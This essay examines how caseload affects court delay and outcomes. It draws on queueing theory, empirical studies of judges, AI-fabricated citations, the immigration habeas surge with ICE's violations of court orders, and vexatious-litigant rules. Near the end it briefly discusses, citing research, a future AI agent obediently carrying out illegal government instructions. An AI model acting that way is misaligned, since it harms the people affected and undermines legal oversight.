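Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why delay can rise suddenly. Take a judge who can close an average of 100 cases a month, and assume that cases arrive at random and need varying amounts of work. If *μ* is the number of cases she can close in a month and *λ* is the number that arrive, the average time a case spends with her, including the wait, is:

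*T = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)*

| New cases a month | Average time with the judge | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1/20 of a month (1.5 days) | 4 |
| 90 | 1/10 of a month (3 days) | 9 |
| 95 | 1/5 of a month (6 days) | 19 |
| 99 | 1 month | 99 |

Increasing a judge's new cases from 80 to 95 a month, a rise of only 19 percent, makes the average case take four times as long. With 80 cases, a fifth of the judge's time is free, so she soon catches up after a busy week. With 95, only a twentieth is free, so a busy week delays cases for much longer. At 100 or more, the backlog keeps growing.

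Real lawsuits last much longer than this, mostly because the parties need time to respond, gather evidence and negotiate. Local habits matter too. Older research on American trial courts found that the expectations of judges and lawyers explained a court's speed better than its caseload did.

The formula also assumes that the judge gives each case the same effort however busy she is. If she works 160 hours a month and can close 100 cases in that time, she spends 96 minutes on each. When arrivals rise from 80 to 95 a month, she can keep the average time at a day and a half by working fast enough to close 115, which gives each case about 83 minutes. The court's statistics would show no extra delay, but each case would get 13 percent less of her time.

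Federal pro se cases have taken about as long since ChatGPT's release as they did before, but this is weak evidence that courts are coping. Judges may have had time to spare, or the new cases may be easy, but judges may also be reading less.

### Why extra judges may not shorten the wait

In 1989 the law professor George Priest argued that delay itself keeps some cases out of court. If a court gets faster, more people find it worth using, and the backlog grows again. In *Induced Litigation* (2004), George and Guthrie summarize Priest's view as saying that backlogs reflect an equilibrium and that reforms therefore change waiting times only in the short term.

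Delay makes a claim worth less to the plaintiff. A tenant with a 90 percent chance of winning $8,000 has a claim worth $7,200 on average. If she needs cash and discounts future money at 20 percent a year, that claim is worth $6,000 to her today when the trial is a year away, but only about $4,170 when it is three years away. If a lawyer would cost her $5,000, suing is worthwhile only in the faster court. Delay also gives plaintiffs a reason to settle for less, so a faster court may have to hold more trials.

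In the queue example, raising the judge's capacity from 100 to 110 cases a month would cut the average time from six days to two if arrivals stayed at 95. If the faster court attracted ten more cases a month, the average would return to six days. The extra capacity would still help, because the court would decide ten more cases a month.

George and Guthrie compare courts to roads. Studies of particular roads have generally found that 1 percent more capacity leads to 0.5 to 1 percent more driving in the long run. They acknowledge that it is hard to separate this effect from the growth that led planners to build the road. George and Guthrie still favor adding judges, because some people with good claims now stay away from court, but they would also expand less formal ways of resolving disputes.

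Some direct evidence from courts comes from *The duration of personal injury litigation* (Spurr, 2000), which tested Priest's theory on about 7,300 medical malpractice claims from Michigan and 114,000 injury claims from New York. A program to reduce delay shortened the time to both settlement and verdict. The share of cases that went to trial did not rise. Annual filings rose, as Priest predicted, but not by enough to cancel the improvement during the years the data cover.

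AI could set off the same process by making drafting cheaper, which would bring in more suits and lengthen the wait until it discourages enough people. High drafting costs deter people whose claims are weak or small, but a long wait deters people who need an answer soon, even if their claims are strong. A tenant who needs her deposit for the next apartment may drop out, while an angry litigant with a hopeless case may be happy to wait.

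### Evidence that caseload changes who wins

The rules on how much appeals courts should defer to trial judges do not depend on how busy the appeals court is. In 1996, Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, suspected that heavy caseloads had made appeals courts more deferential anyway. He also thought trial judges had quietly become more willing to dismiss cases and grant summary judgment. Ten years later, he wrote that the appeals courts had absorbed the growth in cases "relatively painlessly" and that their quality did not seem to have fallen.

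Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, tested the original suspicion using a court that suddenly became busier for reasons unrelated to the cases under study. Comparing busy years with quiet ones would not have been enough, because a rise in appeals often brings in weaker ones, which lose more often.

Such a surge began in 2002, when the Justice Department tried to clear a backlog of about 56,000 people waiting for its immigration appeals board. The board let single members decide most cases, often without giving reasons, and far more people facing deportation took their cases to the federal appeals courts. Most of these appeals went to the Second Circuit, based in New York, and the Ninth Circuit, in the West, where caseloads rose by more than 40 percent in both courts.

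Huang excluded the immigration cases and looked at ordinary civil appeals, such as contract and civil rights disputes. Before the surge, the Second Circuit overturned at least part of the trial court's decision in about 10 percent of these appeals, and the Ninth Circuit did so in about 13 percent. Three years into the surge, both rates had fallen by about four percentage points, so about a third fewer civil appeals succeeded in the two courts. Rates in the other regional circuits stayed roughly flat.

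The immigration appeals had gone straight to the appeals courts, so they could not have changed the civil cases by crowding the trial courts. The number of civil appeals did not shift suddenly either. The drop remained when Huang excluded people without lawyers and cases involving the federal government.

An earlier crisis in the Second Circuit provided another test. By the spring of 1998, five of its 13 seats were vacant, and reversals had fallen sharply. They rebounded after the Senate filled four of the seats. The share of judges appointed by Democrats grew both when the seats emptied and when they filled, so a simple shift in the court's politics cannot explain why reversals fell and then recovered.

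Fewer reversals do not necessarily mean worse decisions. Huang notes that a rushed appeals court may be right to trust a trial judge who had more time. Huang also warns against assuming that another surge of the same size would have the same effect, because some cases take much more work than others. But the results suggest that a person's chance of winning a contract appeal depended partly on how many other people were appealing deportation orders.

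#### What Israeli judges did with extra time

Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, studied a reduction in judges' caseloads. In 2012 Israel tried holding civil hearings in the evening and appointed six senior registrars, officials with the powers of a judge in small civil cases. It sent them to two of the country's six court districts because the courthouses there were conveniently located and had parking, shops and security guards. The choice had nothing to do with how well the courts were working. The number of civil cases per judge fell by 12 percent in one district and 16 percent in the other.

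Engel and Weinshall drew a random sample of 2,085 small claims that ended in 2011 or 2014. They left out cases the new registrars decided, so the figures show how the existing judges used the time they gained.

| | Extra staff, 2011 | Extra staff, 2014 | Other districts, 2011 | Other districts, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ruled on the merits | 20% | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| Parties settled | 38% | 30% | 48% | 49% |
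| Judge heard a witness | 55% | 67% | 58% | 56% |
| Average length of judgment, in pages | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Plaintiff won everything | 9% | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| Average share of the claim recovered | 32% | 47% | 34% | 36% |

The rate of complete victories for plaintiffs rose by 17 percentage points in the two districts with extra staff and fell by one point elsewhere, so the estimated effect is 18 points. Case duration did not change significantly. Judges used their extra time to examine cases more carefully, so the registrars would seem to have achieved little if judged only on speed.

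Plaintiffs may have gained because they have to prove their claims. Ruling for a plaintiff usually requires a judge to work through the evidence, while rejecting the claim leaves things as they are. Engel and Weinshall also suggest that overworked judges may be reluctant, perhaps unconsciously, to encourage more lawsuits. If so, overload would hurt the people AI has brought into federal court, who are mostly plaintiffs without lawyers.

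These effects are surprisingly large for such a modest cut in caseload. Only two districts received extra staff, so something else that changed there could account for part of the difference. The settlement results were also weaker under the strictest statistical test. Nobody knows which judgments were correct, and judges who respond this way to extra time might not respond in the opposite way to lost time. Still, like the tenant's deposit dispute, the cases were small claims by individuals, almost always without lawyers.

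The registrars' arrival also tests Priest's argument. Filings in the two districts did not rise to fill the new capacity. People who go to small claims court only once may not know how busy the judges are, whereas the injury lawyers in Spurr's data probably did.

#### Other studies of busy judges

Engel and Weinshall review several studies that link heavy caseloads to changes in judges' decisions. Heavy caseloads led judges to rely more on rules that let them dismiss cases early. Busy federal judges were less likely to give sentences below the official guidelines, which meant longer prison terms. Another study found that judges ruled less consistently when they had more cases. But research in Pennsylvania found no significant link between caseload and sentencing.

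In an older study of Israeli courts, Beenstock and Haitovsky found that judges closed more cases when they had more of them. They concluded that appointing more judges did little to increase a court's output. Critics said the study ignored the limits on judges' time. The study also measured output by counting closed cases, so it could not detect the extra witnesses and longer judgments that Engel and Weinshall found.

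The recent jump in federal civil filings came mostly from immigration detainees' petitions and raised annual filings per judgeship by 18 percent. That increase is less than half the surge in Huang's study but slightly larger than the cut in Israel. As in Huang's study, the pressure could affect unrelated civil cases, including any that people bring with AI's help.

### Invented cases in filings and court orders

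Judges rely on the parties to tell them which earlier cases matter, so a fabricated citation can lead to a wrong decision. It also wastes the judge's time, because the judge has to search for the case, ask the person who cited it for an explanation, and decide whether to impose a penalty.

Kaste (2026) reports in *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* that Damien Charlotin's database of decisions about AI-fabricated material held more than 1,200 entries in early April 2026, about 800 of them from American courts. It passed 2,000 by mid-November, growing by an average of three or four decisions a day. Hicks reports that more than 800 of those decisions involved licensed lawyers.

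The database includes only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. The rapid growth could therefore reflect more AI use, more careless users or more suspicious judges. Nobody knows how many invented cases went unnoticed.

Fabricated cases are also among the easier errors to find. Hicks lists other errors, such as citing a real case for a point it doesn't support, or relying on a decision that another court has set aside. If a brief cites 20 cases and it takes a minute to check that each one exists, the judge or a clerk needs 20 minutes. Reading each one for 15 minutes to see whether it supports the argument takes five hours, more than a federal district judge has for the average civil case. Citation checkers can speed up the first task, but the second still requires careful reading.

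The opponent often does this checking because it has a reason to find mistakes. That safeguard is missing when the opponent never responds, and weak when the opponent has no lawyer. It also fails when the judge signs an order that one side's lawyer drafted, which often happens in busy courts.

In 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, because the order relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it. The wife had to appeal to get it thrown out, and many people could not afford to do that or would not know that the cases were fake. If nobody appeals, an invented case can gain some credibility, because later researchers will find it cited in a real court order.

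Judges' own staff have made similar mistakes. In October 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help draft rulings that contained serious errors. The rulings had been released without the courts' usual checks, and both judges had already withdrawn them. Checking citations is an easy step to skip when a court is short of time, though these cases do not prove that heavy workloads caused the errors.

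Prosecutors have also submitted filings with AI errors. In 2025, the district attorney of Nevada County, California, acknowledged that a prosecutor had used AI to prepare a filing that contained an inaccurate citation. He said the office withdrew the filing after finding the mistake. Such an error can do more harm than one in a dispute over money, because the defendant may be in jail while the court considers the filing. Judges may also check a prosecutor's citations less closely than those of a person without a lawyer.

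### How judges describe the burden

Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal district judge in Minnesota, has called the surge in AI-assisted pro se filings "an existential threat to the federal courts." The remark appears in *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, an alert to business clients from the law firm ArentFox Schiff that draws on a New York Times article. The firm warns that baseless cases may now survive early screening and last longer, but federal data do not yet show this.

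Three judges on Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal gave a similar warning in September 2026. They wrote that AI makes it easy for lawyers and people representing themselves to produce long, confusing documents, and that "busy courts can drown in a flood of filings." *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the judges were criticizing a family lawyer's motion, which they found frivolous and late. The motion took up their time whether or not AI wrote it. The lawyer denies using AI to write court filings, and judges can mistake ordinary bad writing for AI.

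Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, has a more favorable view and reports that AI-assisted filings are often clearer. A clear complaint can save a judge a lot of work. It also helps a tenant if the judge can quickly see that the tenant reported mold in March and the landlord did nothing until August.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because AI can make each document easier to read while increasing the number of documents. The average time a judge spends on each early pro se docket entry would have to fall by 61 percent to offset the 158 percent rise in such entries. Clearer writing is unlikely to save that much on its own, although many of the new entries may be routine notices that take little time.

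Polished writing can also make it harder to decide which filings deserve attention. In *A flood at the courthouse door, part three*, Seyedin-Noor (2026) recalls recognizing pro se filings by their style as a law clerk for a federal judge. Seyedin-Noor, who now runs a law firm, expects AI to remove that difference. This would help people with good claims whose clumsy writing used to count against them, but it would also deprive judges and clerks of a quick, if unfair, way to sort their reading.

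Seyedin-Noor also expects lawyers to file more long-shot motions, such as doubtful requests for summary judgment, when drafting is cheap. A judge has to read a lot to reject these motions.

Judges were complaining about the volume of cases long before AI, and the phrase "crisis of volume" dates from the 1970s. Their accounts are good evidence of what the work feels like in particular courts, but studies of caseload are better evidence of whether people are getting worse decisions.

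### Who is harmed most

Delay does the most harm to people who cannot go on with their lives until the court rules, and the clearest example is a person awaiting trial in jail. *Justice Delayed*, by Albrecht, Hawilo and colleagues, describes felony cases in Cook County, Illinois, that remain open for years while defendants and victims repeatedly return to court. Defendants have a legal right to a speedy trial, but they have great difficulty enforcing it.

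In civil cases, delay usually favors whoever has the money or the property. If the landlord owes the tenant $8,000 and a trial takes the median 33.7 months, the landlord could earn about $1,100 on that money at 5 percent interest. Requiring the landlord to pay interest on the judgment could cancel the gain, but it would not help the tenant pay her rent in the meantime. Governments can benefit from delay too, since a disputed policy often stays in force until a judge stops it.

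Courts can protect urgent cases by hearing them first, as many federal appeals courts do with criminal appeals. But this delays other cases, so ordinary civil cases may bear much of the pressure when other kinds of cases surge.

Less careful review tends to hurt whichever side needs the judge to look closely, which on appeal is the side that lost in the trial court. Governments and businesses already do better than individuals in the federal appeals courts, and greater deference to trial judges would help them keep their earlier victories. In the Israeli small claims cases, closer attention helped the plaintiffs, who were trying to prove that someone owed them money.

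People with unusual but valid claims also depend on a patient reader. In 1953 Justice Robert Jackson warned that when prisoners file too many worthless petitions, a judge who has to search a haystack for a needle may come to feel that "the needle is not worth the search." AI could make this worse if it gives strong and weak complaints the same professional tone and many of the same citations.

In debt cases, the defendant needs the judge to review the claim carefully. If she never receives the papers, the judge is the only person left who might notice that the debt buyer has the wrong amount or no proof that it owns the debt.

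## Suits against the government

People most need courts to restrain the government, because it can lock them up or deport them. The government is also the strongest repeat player. In the studies of federal appeals, the federal government's advantage over individuals was more than five times as large as businesses' advantage over individuals.

### What makes a government hard to sue

The Justice Department has lawyers throughout the country, and taxpayers pay them whether they win or lose. The department also gets 60 days to answer a complaint instead of the usual 21.

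Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the federal government for money unless Congress has allowed it. Congress has allowed many such suits, but with conditions. If a postal truck hit the tenant's car, for example, she would first have to file a claim with the Postal Service and might wait six months before she could sue. A judge would then decide the case without a jury.

Suing an individual official is also hard. Under qualified immunity, an official pays damages only for violating a right that earlier decisions had clearly established. This makes selective settlement more valuable to a government, because settling its worst cases avoids the decisions that would establish the right. Neither doctrine normally blocks a habeas petition, in which a detainee asks for release instead of money.

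The Solicitor General, a senior Justice Department lawyer, decides which of the federal government's losses to appeal. If the government doesn't appeal, it can still make the same argument against the next person. A judge can often stop a private company from rearguing an issue it has already lost, but the Supreme Court largely exempted the federal government from that rule in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984).

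Officials can avoid a ruling by giving the person who sued what she wants. In a Tulane University study of nearly 500 habeas petitions by immigration detainees in Louisiana, judges ordered a release in only five cases, according to ProPublica. But Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) released 112 people while their petitions were pending, which let judges dismiss the cases. The study calls these releases "shadow wins." They freed the people who had sued, but the next detainee had to start over, WWNO (2021) reported. Courts had also begun to let ICE take roughly 60 days to respond to petitions, despite setting deadlines of about 20 days.

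A government can also act before a judge has time to rule. Detainees generally have to file in the district where ICE is holding them, so an overnight transfer can change which court hears the case and which appeals court's decisions that court must follow. Politico's *How ICE Defies Judges’ Orders to Release Detainees, Step by Step* describes judges who believed that ICE had rushed detainees across state lines to thwart the detainees' cases.

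### The surge in habeas petitions

Until 2025, many immigrants arrested inside the country could ask for a bond hearing before an immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department. Those the judge considered neither dangerous nor likely to flee could pay a deposit and live at home while their cases continued. That summer, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, declared that it had to detain nearly all of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *ICE Detainees Successfully ‘Swarm’ Courts Seeking Due Process* (2025). In September, the Justice Department's immigration appeals board endorsed the policy. After that, many detainees could seek release only by filing a habeas petition in federal court.

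Detainees filed 100,793 habeas cases from January 2025 to December 1, 2026, according to *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026). The count includes some petitions that people filed more than once. Official figures in Bloomberg Law's *Immigrant Bids for Detention Release Jumped Over 400% Last Year* (2026) imply 432 petitions in fiscal 2024 and 2,305 in fiscal 2025, which ended just as the surge was beginning.

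The petitions were spread very unevenly across districts. The Western District of Texas received 10,004. The Eastern District of California received 9,358, or about 1,560 for each of its six judgeships, while the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco, received 205.

The detention policy, not AI, caused this surge. Petitions multiplied after the policy changed, more than two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Filings peaked in February 2026 and began to slow in April, while AI models kept improving. Immigration detention had also grown, from about 40,000 people when President Trump took office to more than 70,000, according to ProPublica.

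Detainees could also file without AI. One man held in California told Fresnoland (2026) that he taught himself to prepare petitions using the detention center's library and information from outside legal groups, then helped others write theirs. Fresnoland reports that lawyers often charge thousands of dollars for a habeas case.

By February 2026, more than 300 judges had ruled against the detention policy and 14 had upheld it, according to a Politico count cited by ProPublica. The government did better on appeal. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the policy in February, and the Eighth Circuit, which includes Minnesota, did so in March. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a dispute over the policy, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy*. DHS says it is applying the law as written.

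### How courts and government lawyers coped

Federal law requires judges to expedite habeas cases, so a surge in petitions delays other civil suits. Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Detention Cases Weigh on Courts, Months After Spike* (2026) reports that courts trained staff attorneys to handle the petitions, borrowed judges from other districts, brought in semi-retired ones and got approval to hire more staff. Our Tupelo reports that the chief judge in the Middle District of Louisiana appointed a public defender to help detainees who had no lawyer.

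Even so, as of spring 2026, judges had decided fewer than 8,000 of the more than 34,000 petitions filed since January 2025, according to a nonprofit's count reported in News From The States. Many of the undecided petitions were recent, so the figures don't mean that judges had ignored three-quarters of all petitions.

The courts that took longest to rule on immigrants' detention were not the busiest. *These Judges Take Months to Decide If Immigrants Have Been Unlawfully Detained* (Astudillo, 2026) analyzed more than 70,000 cases. Judges in parts of Mississippi and Louisiana usually took three months or more. Judges in California and Florida usually took weeks, and those in Minnesota often took less than two weeks. Mississippi was slower than California even though it received only about a tenth as many petitions as California's Eastern District.

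The volume of cases alone therefore can't explain the longest waits. Some courts have fewer judges available, and the appeals courts disagree about the law. But a court can choose how quickly to demand an answer from the government and how many judges to assign.

Delay can defeat even a strong claim. Some detainees asked to be deported because they could not bear to wait in detention any longer, and the government deported others before a judge ruled. Their petitions count as closed cases, although no judge decided whether their detention was lawful.

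The surge overwhelmed government lawyers as well. Daniel Rosen, the U.S. attorney in Minnesota, told a court that his civil division was at 50 percent capacity and his staff were continuously working overtime. Another government lawyer there, Julie Le, told a judge that "the system sucks, this job sucks." She said she wished the judge would hold her in contempt so she could get a full night's sleep (maxwellcommons, 2026, *The Habeas Rabbit*).

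The administration had chosen to detain far more people without bond hearings, and it controlled how many lawyers it assigned to defend that choice. The Justice Department still blamed "rogue judges" for the caseload.

### Orders that officials disobeyed

Winning a habeas case often gets the detainee only a bond hearing. Michigan Public (2026) tracked more than 800 petitions in Michigan and found that judges ruled most of the detentions unlawful. Many of their orders required the government to release the person or hold a hearing within a few business days, and to report what it had done.

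In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, Minnesota's chief federal judge, published a list of 96 orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases. He acknowledged that busy judges had compiled the list in a hurry and had undoubtedly made mistakes. According to Schiltz's *Tobay Robles v. Noem Supplemental Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), Rosen accused the court of wildly overstating the problem. Schiltz later counted 210 violated orders in 143 cases.

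A judge in New Jersey made the government review its compliance with court orders in the state. The government found 56 violations in 547 cases filed since early December, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reason (2026) reports 72 violated orders, and another judge later called the government's list incomplete. ICE moved detainees out of the state despite orders not to at least 17 times, and it mistakenly sent one person to Peru, according to The Independent. The government attributed the transfers to delays in passing on the judges' orders.

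Pompilio and Wittes (2026) published the broadest early count in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*. The table shows the main kinds of violation they found. Some cases appear in more than one row.

| Violation | Cases, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Missed or late court filings | 143 |
| Late or unconfirmed release | 110 |
| Release with conditions the court had not allowed | 50 |
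| Transfer out of the district despite an order | 49 |
| Failure to return the detainee's property | 49 |
| Failure to bring the detainee back to the district | 36 |
| Failure to hand over evidence | 33 |
| Failure to hold a bond hearing | 30 |
| Deportation despite an order | 8 |

The violations vary greatly in seriousness. In one case, the government reported a detainee's release about a day late. In another, a judge issued an order at 10:06 a.m. barring ICE from moving a man out of Minnesota, and ICE moved him at 2:10 that afternoon. Even a late filing can matter, because the missing document is often the government's explanation for holding someone.

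*1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that officials had violated court orders in at least 1,444 cases by December 2026. That is about 1.4 percent of all the petitions filed, but the true rate is probably higher, because many petitions never led to an order that officials could violate, and the tally includes only violations that somebody found. In New Jersey, where the government had to search its own files, there was about one violation for every ten cases.

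Pompilio and Wittes found that follow-up orders, hearings and threats of contempt eventually made the government comply in almost all of their 300 cases. Findings of contempt were rare, and most cases ended without anyone identifying the officials responsible. An official could therefore hold someone for an extra week at little personal risk.

Officials may be less likely to obey a court order to change a policy than one to free a single person, because giving up a policy is a much larger concession. Fortune (2026) reports that officials eventually backed down in only about a third of 31 lawsuits involving violations of court orders, though this small group of contested cases may not be typical.

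By late 2026, judges and officials were arguing over whether a release order prevents a new arrest. The Dispute Index's *ICE re-arrests immigrants freed by judges; courts weigh contempt* (2026) describes at least 18 people in Colorado whom ICE arrested again after judges ordered their release. DHS argues that a release order does not bar later enforcement. That could be reasonable if new facts justified an arrest months later, but an arrest moments after the ruling makes the ruling almost worthless. On November 24, Legal AF, a legal commentary newsletter, reported that a Colorado judge had found ICE officials in contempt over one such arrest.

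Disobedience also takes up judges' time. Judges normally apply the "presumption of regularity," assuming that officials have acted properly unless there is evidence otherwise. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents courts withdrawing that trust. A judge who can't rely on a report that ICE has released someone has to ask for proof, which leaves less time for the next petition.

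### How each side has used AI

There is more evidence of AI use by the government in these cases than by the detainees. In a Michigan habeas case, the Justice Department cited a decision called *Taylor v. Hott* that the judge could not find. She concluded that generative AI had probably invented it, according to Law & Crime's *'Nonexistent case law'*. She imposed no sanctions but warned the government not to do it again.

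Overworked lawyers have a strong reason to use AI but little time to check its output. In one case, which did not involve habeas, a Justice Department lawyer resigned over errors in a brief he had prepared with AI. He said he had been working on several filings and had "put too much on myself," according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error*.

AI could still help detainees by speeding up the government's responses. Missed and late filings were the most common violation in Pompilio and Wittes's count, and a detainee may stay locked up until the government's lawyer responds. A reliable drafting tool could shorten that wait, as long as someone checked the citations and ICE gave the lawyer accurate facts.

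It is unclear how many detainees or their lawyers used AI. Court rules keep most habeas petitions off the public internet, so researchers can't easily run AI detectors on them. The Habeas Rabbit, a prototype for immigration lawyers, fills in petitions and works out which officials to name, since that differs from court to court. Its developer does not mention generative AI, and ordinary software could do that work.

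Outsiders have used AI to monitor the government. Pompilio and Wittes had Claude write programs that searched public court dockets across the country for violations, and people then checked every case. A judge sees only the violations in her own cases, so a national list can reveal a pattern that would otherwise look like scattered mistakes.

*'Defense by ChatGPT'* (Cole, 2026) reports that the Justice Department lawyers who used an AI detector against the defense in the voter fraud case also complained of "multiple frivolous motions that waste judicial resources." But a judge can tell whether a motion is frivolous only by reading it, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it.

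### *Trump v. CASA* and the number of suits

Some federal judges had used a single lawsuit to stop a national policy by issuing a universal injunction, which barred the government from applying the policy to anyone, including people who had not sued. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA*, a dispute over an order restricting birthright citizenship, that federal judges probably lack the power to do this. They can give full relief to the people who sued but generally cannot block the policy for everyone else.

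The government can therefore lose a case and keep applying the policy to other people. If a fifth of those affected sue and 90 percent of those who sue win, the policy still covers 82 percent of those affected. Protecting the rest takes more suits or a class action. For a class action, a judge must find that the members' claims have enough in common, and the case usually needs experienced lawyers. The Court left open whether the law that governs federal agencies still allows judges to strike down a regulation for everyone.

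The wave of habeas cases shows what can happen when courts have to review a national policy one person at a time. Hundreds of judges had to consider much the same legal question. *CASA* was not the main reason for the wave, because a habeas petition normally concerns one person and a 1996 law already barred most courts from issuing group-wide injunctions against much of the immigration detention system.

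### Whether AI strengthens the check on government

One argument for AI is that it could give more people access to the courts. Most people who think an official has wronged them never sue, and *CASA* makes it more important that each of them can. An agency might change a policy if it faced 10,000 suits over it instead of ten. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers in federal civil rights cases has risen sharply since ChatGPT's release.

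That rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because the category also includes suits against private employers and landlords. *The New Pro Se* reports that the share of cases without lawyers fell in two categories that are mostly against the federal government, by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases and 3.7 points in immigration cases. The Vermont suits over delayed immigration applications remain the clearest example of people using AI to challenge the federal government.

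In Britain, the growth is easier to see in complaints that never reach a court. TechRadar's *"Everyone's got a free lawyer"* reports that complaints to public bodies have grown greatly in number and length, and that many public servants blame chatbots. Complaining to a local council is free and, unlike a lawsuit, carries no risk of having to pay the council's legal costs. The article describes staff struggling without extra money but does not show how many of the new complaints are justified.

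The opposing argument is that a high volume of suits helps an official who can wait. Overloaded judges may miss strong claims among weak ones or take too long to reach them, while the policy stays in force. In *The Soft Suspension of Habeas Corpus*, Kocher argues that the president may not need to suspend habeas corpus officially if enforcement agencies and government lawyers can suspend it in practice. That description fits a detainee who gives up after three months in Mississippi better than one whom a Minnesota judge frees in ten days.

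A rough calculation shows when each argument would be right. Suppose the government unlawfully detains 10,000 people, each of whom would spend 180 days in detention without a court's help. If a share *s* of them file petitions, judges grant 90 percent and each ruling takes *t* days, the petitions prevent this many days of detention:

*10,000 × s × 0.9 × (180 − t)*

| Share who file | Wait for a ruling | Days of detention prevented |
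|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 days | 299,000 |
| 60% | 14 days | 896,000 |
| 60% | 90 days | 486,000 |
| 60% | 150 days | 162,000 |

If AI tripled the number of petitions and judges kept up, the petitions would prevent three times as much detention. If the wait grew to 90 days, they would still prevent more detention in total, but successful petitioners who would have filed without AI would each spend 76 more days locked up. If the wait exceeded about 125 days, the petitions would prevent less detention than before the increase. This assumes that the extra claims are as strong as the original ones; weak claims would add to the wait without freeing anyone.

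More petitions do little good if officials ignore the rulings, and AI could also affect whether officials comply. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal instructions, especially when the agents work for governments. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders or report them, and an obedient AI agent might not. This concern is about future systems, since the disobedience in the habeas cases involved human officials, and some of it came from disorganization.

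Researchers could use the habeas surge to test whether a high volume of petitions crowds out other claims, much as Huang tested the effect of deportation appeals on ordinary civil cases. They could compare civil rights suits against officials in California's Eastern District with those in its Northern District, before and after the surge. If plaintiffs began to wait longer or lose more often only in the Eastern District, the petitions would be the likely cause. To test the effect of AI, lawyers could review a sample of dismissed complaints from before and after ChatGPT's release without knowing which period each came from. If a larger share of the later complaints had merit, that would suggest judges were missing more sound claims.

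Researchers should also look at what officials do after they lose. If an agency changes its policy after many defeats, the additional suits protect people who never sued. That has not happened so far with the detention policy. By September 2026, hundreds of federal judges had ruled against it, according to *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran 2026), and the administration was still defending it.

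## Vexatious-litigant rules and whom they miss

If weak claims crowd out strong ones, an obvious remedy is to restrict the people who file the most weak claims. Courts did this long before AI by requiring vexatious litigants to get a judge's permission before filing again. These pre-filing orders limit the right to go to court, so judges must take several steps before issuing one.

### How a federal court restricts someone

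Suppose the tenant loses her mold case and can't accept it. She sues the landlord again over the same facts, then sues its lawyers, then the judge. She writes each complaint in an evening with a chatbot. The landlord asks the federal court for a pre-filing order.

A federal court's power to restrict litigants comes from the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work. The act sets out no procedure for these restrictions, so appeals courts have written their own. The Ninth Circuit's *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990) set the procedure for federal courts in California and other western states. Steven De Long had served two short jail terms for contempt and filed three habeas petitions after his release, too late for habeas relief. A judge then barred him from filing "any further action or papers" without permission. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the petitions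 had to fail but threw out the order because the judge had skipped every step it considered necessary.

The judge must first tell the tenant that the court is considering an order and let her argue against it, though a chance to respond in writing can be enough. The judge must then list the cases and motions that justify a restriction. In earlier cases that the Ninth Circuit cited, the lists covered 35 related complaints, more than 50 frivolous cases and more than 600 complaints.

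The court must then find that the litigant's filings are frivolous or form a pattern of harassment. Frequent losses are not enough. De Long's petitions failed because the court lacked jurisdiction, and the Ninth Circuit held that this alone did not make them frivolous.

The order must also fit the abuse. An order against the tenant could cover new suits about the apartment, but it should not stop her from suing an employer who fails to pay her. To file a suit the order covers, she sends the court her proposed complaint and asks for permission. A judge still has to read the complaint, so the order saves the court less time than it saves the landlord, which needs no lawyer unless the judge lets the case proceed.

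A few long-running cases rarely justify a vexatious-litigant order. In *Ringgold-Lockhart v. County of Los Angeles* (2014), a trial judge relied on the filings in two federal cases to impose one on a lawyer who was suing on her own behalf. The Ninth Circuit vacated the order, noting that judges have other ways to control a litigant's conduct within a case.

#### The man with 400 lawsuits

The hardest cases involve people who file in bulk and are partly right. Jarek Molski, who uses a wheelchair, had brought about 400 suits under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), many against small restaurants. He had taken only one to trial on the merits and settled the rest. One of his suits, over a hand he scraped on a restroom door, reached the Ninth Circuit as *Molski v. Evergreen Dynasty Corp* (2007). He had sued 363 days after his visit and claimed at least $4,000 for each day, a total of at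 least $1,452,000.

The trial judge found that Molski had "plainly lied" about his injuries. Thirteen of his complaints described nearly identical injuries in a single five-day period. The Ninth Circuit upheld a pre-filing order against him even though many of the businesses had probably broken the law. It stressed that neither the number of suits nor the use of a template would have justified the order without the false claims. The ADA gives private plaintiffs no damages, so most people have little reason to sue under it, and a few committed plaintiffs bring most of the cases.

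Molski had a lawyer in every case, and the judge put the law firm under a similar order. In 2004 the firm filed at least 223 suits that matched down to the typing errors. It also sent unrepresented defendants a letter with "friendly advice" not to hire a lawyer. Federal courts can therefore restrict represented parties and the lawyers who file for them. But the orders covered only ADA claims in one of California's four federal districts, and a judge in another district had refused to declare Molski vexatious.

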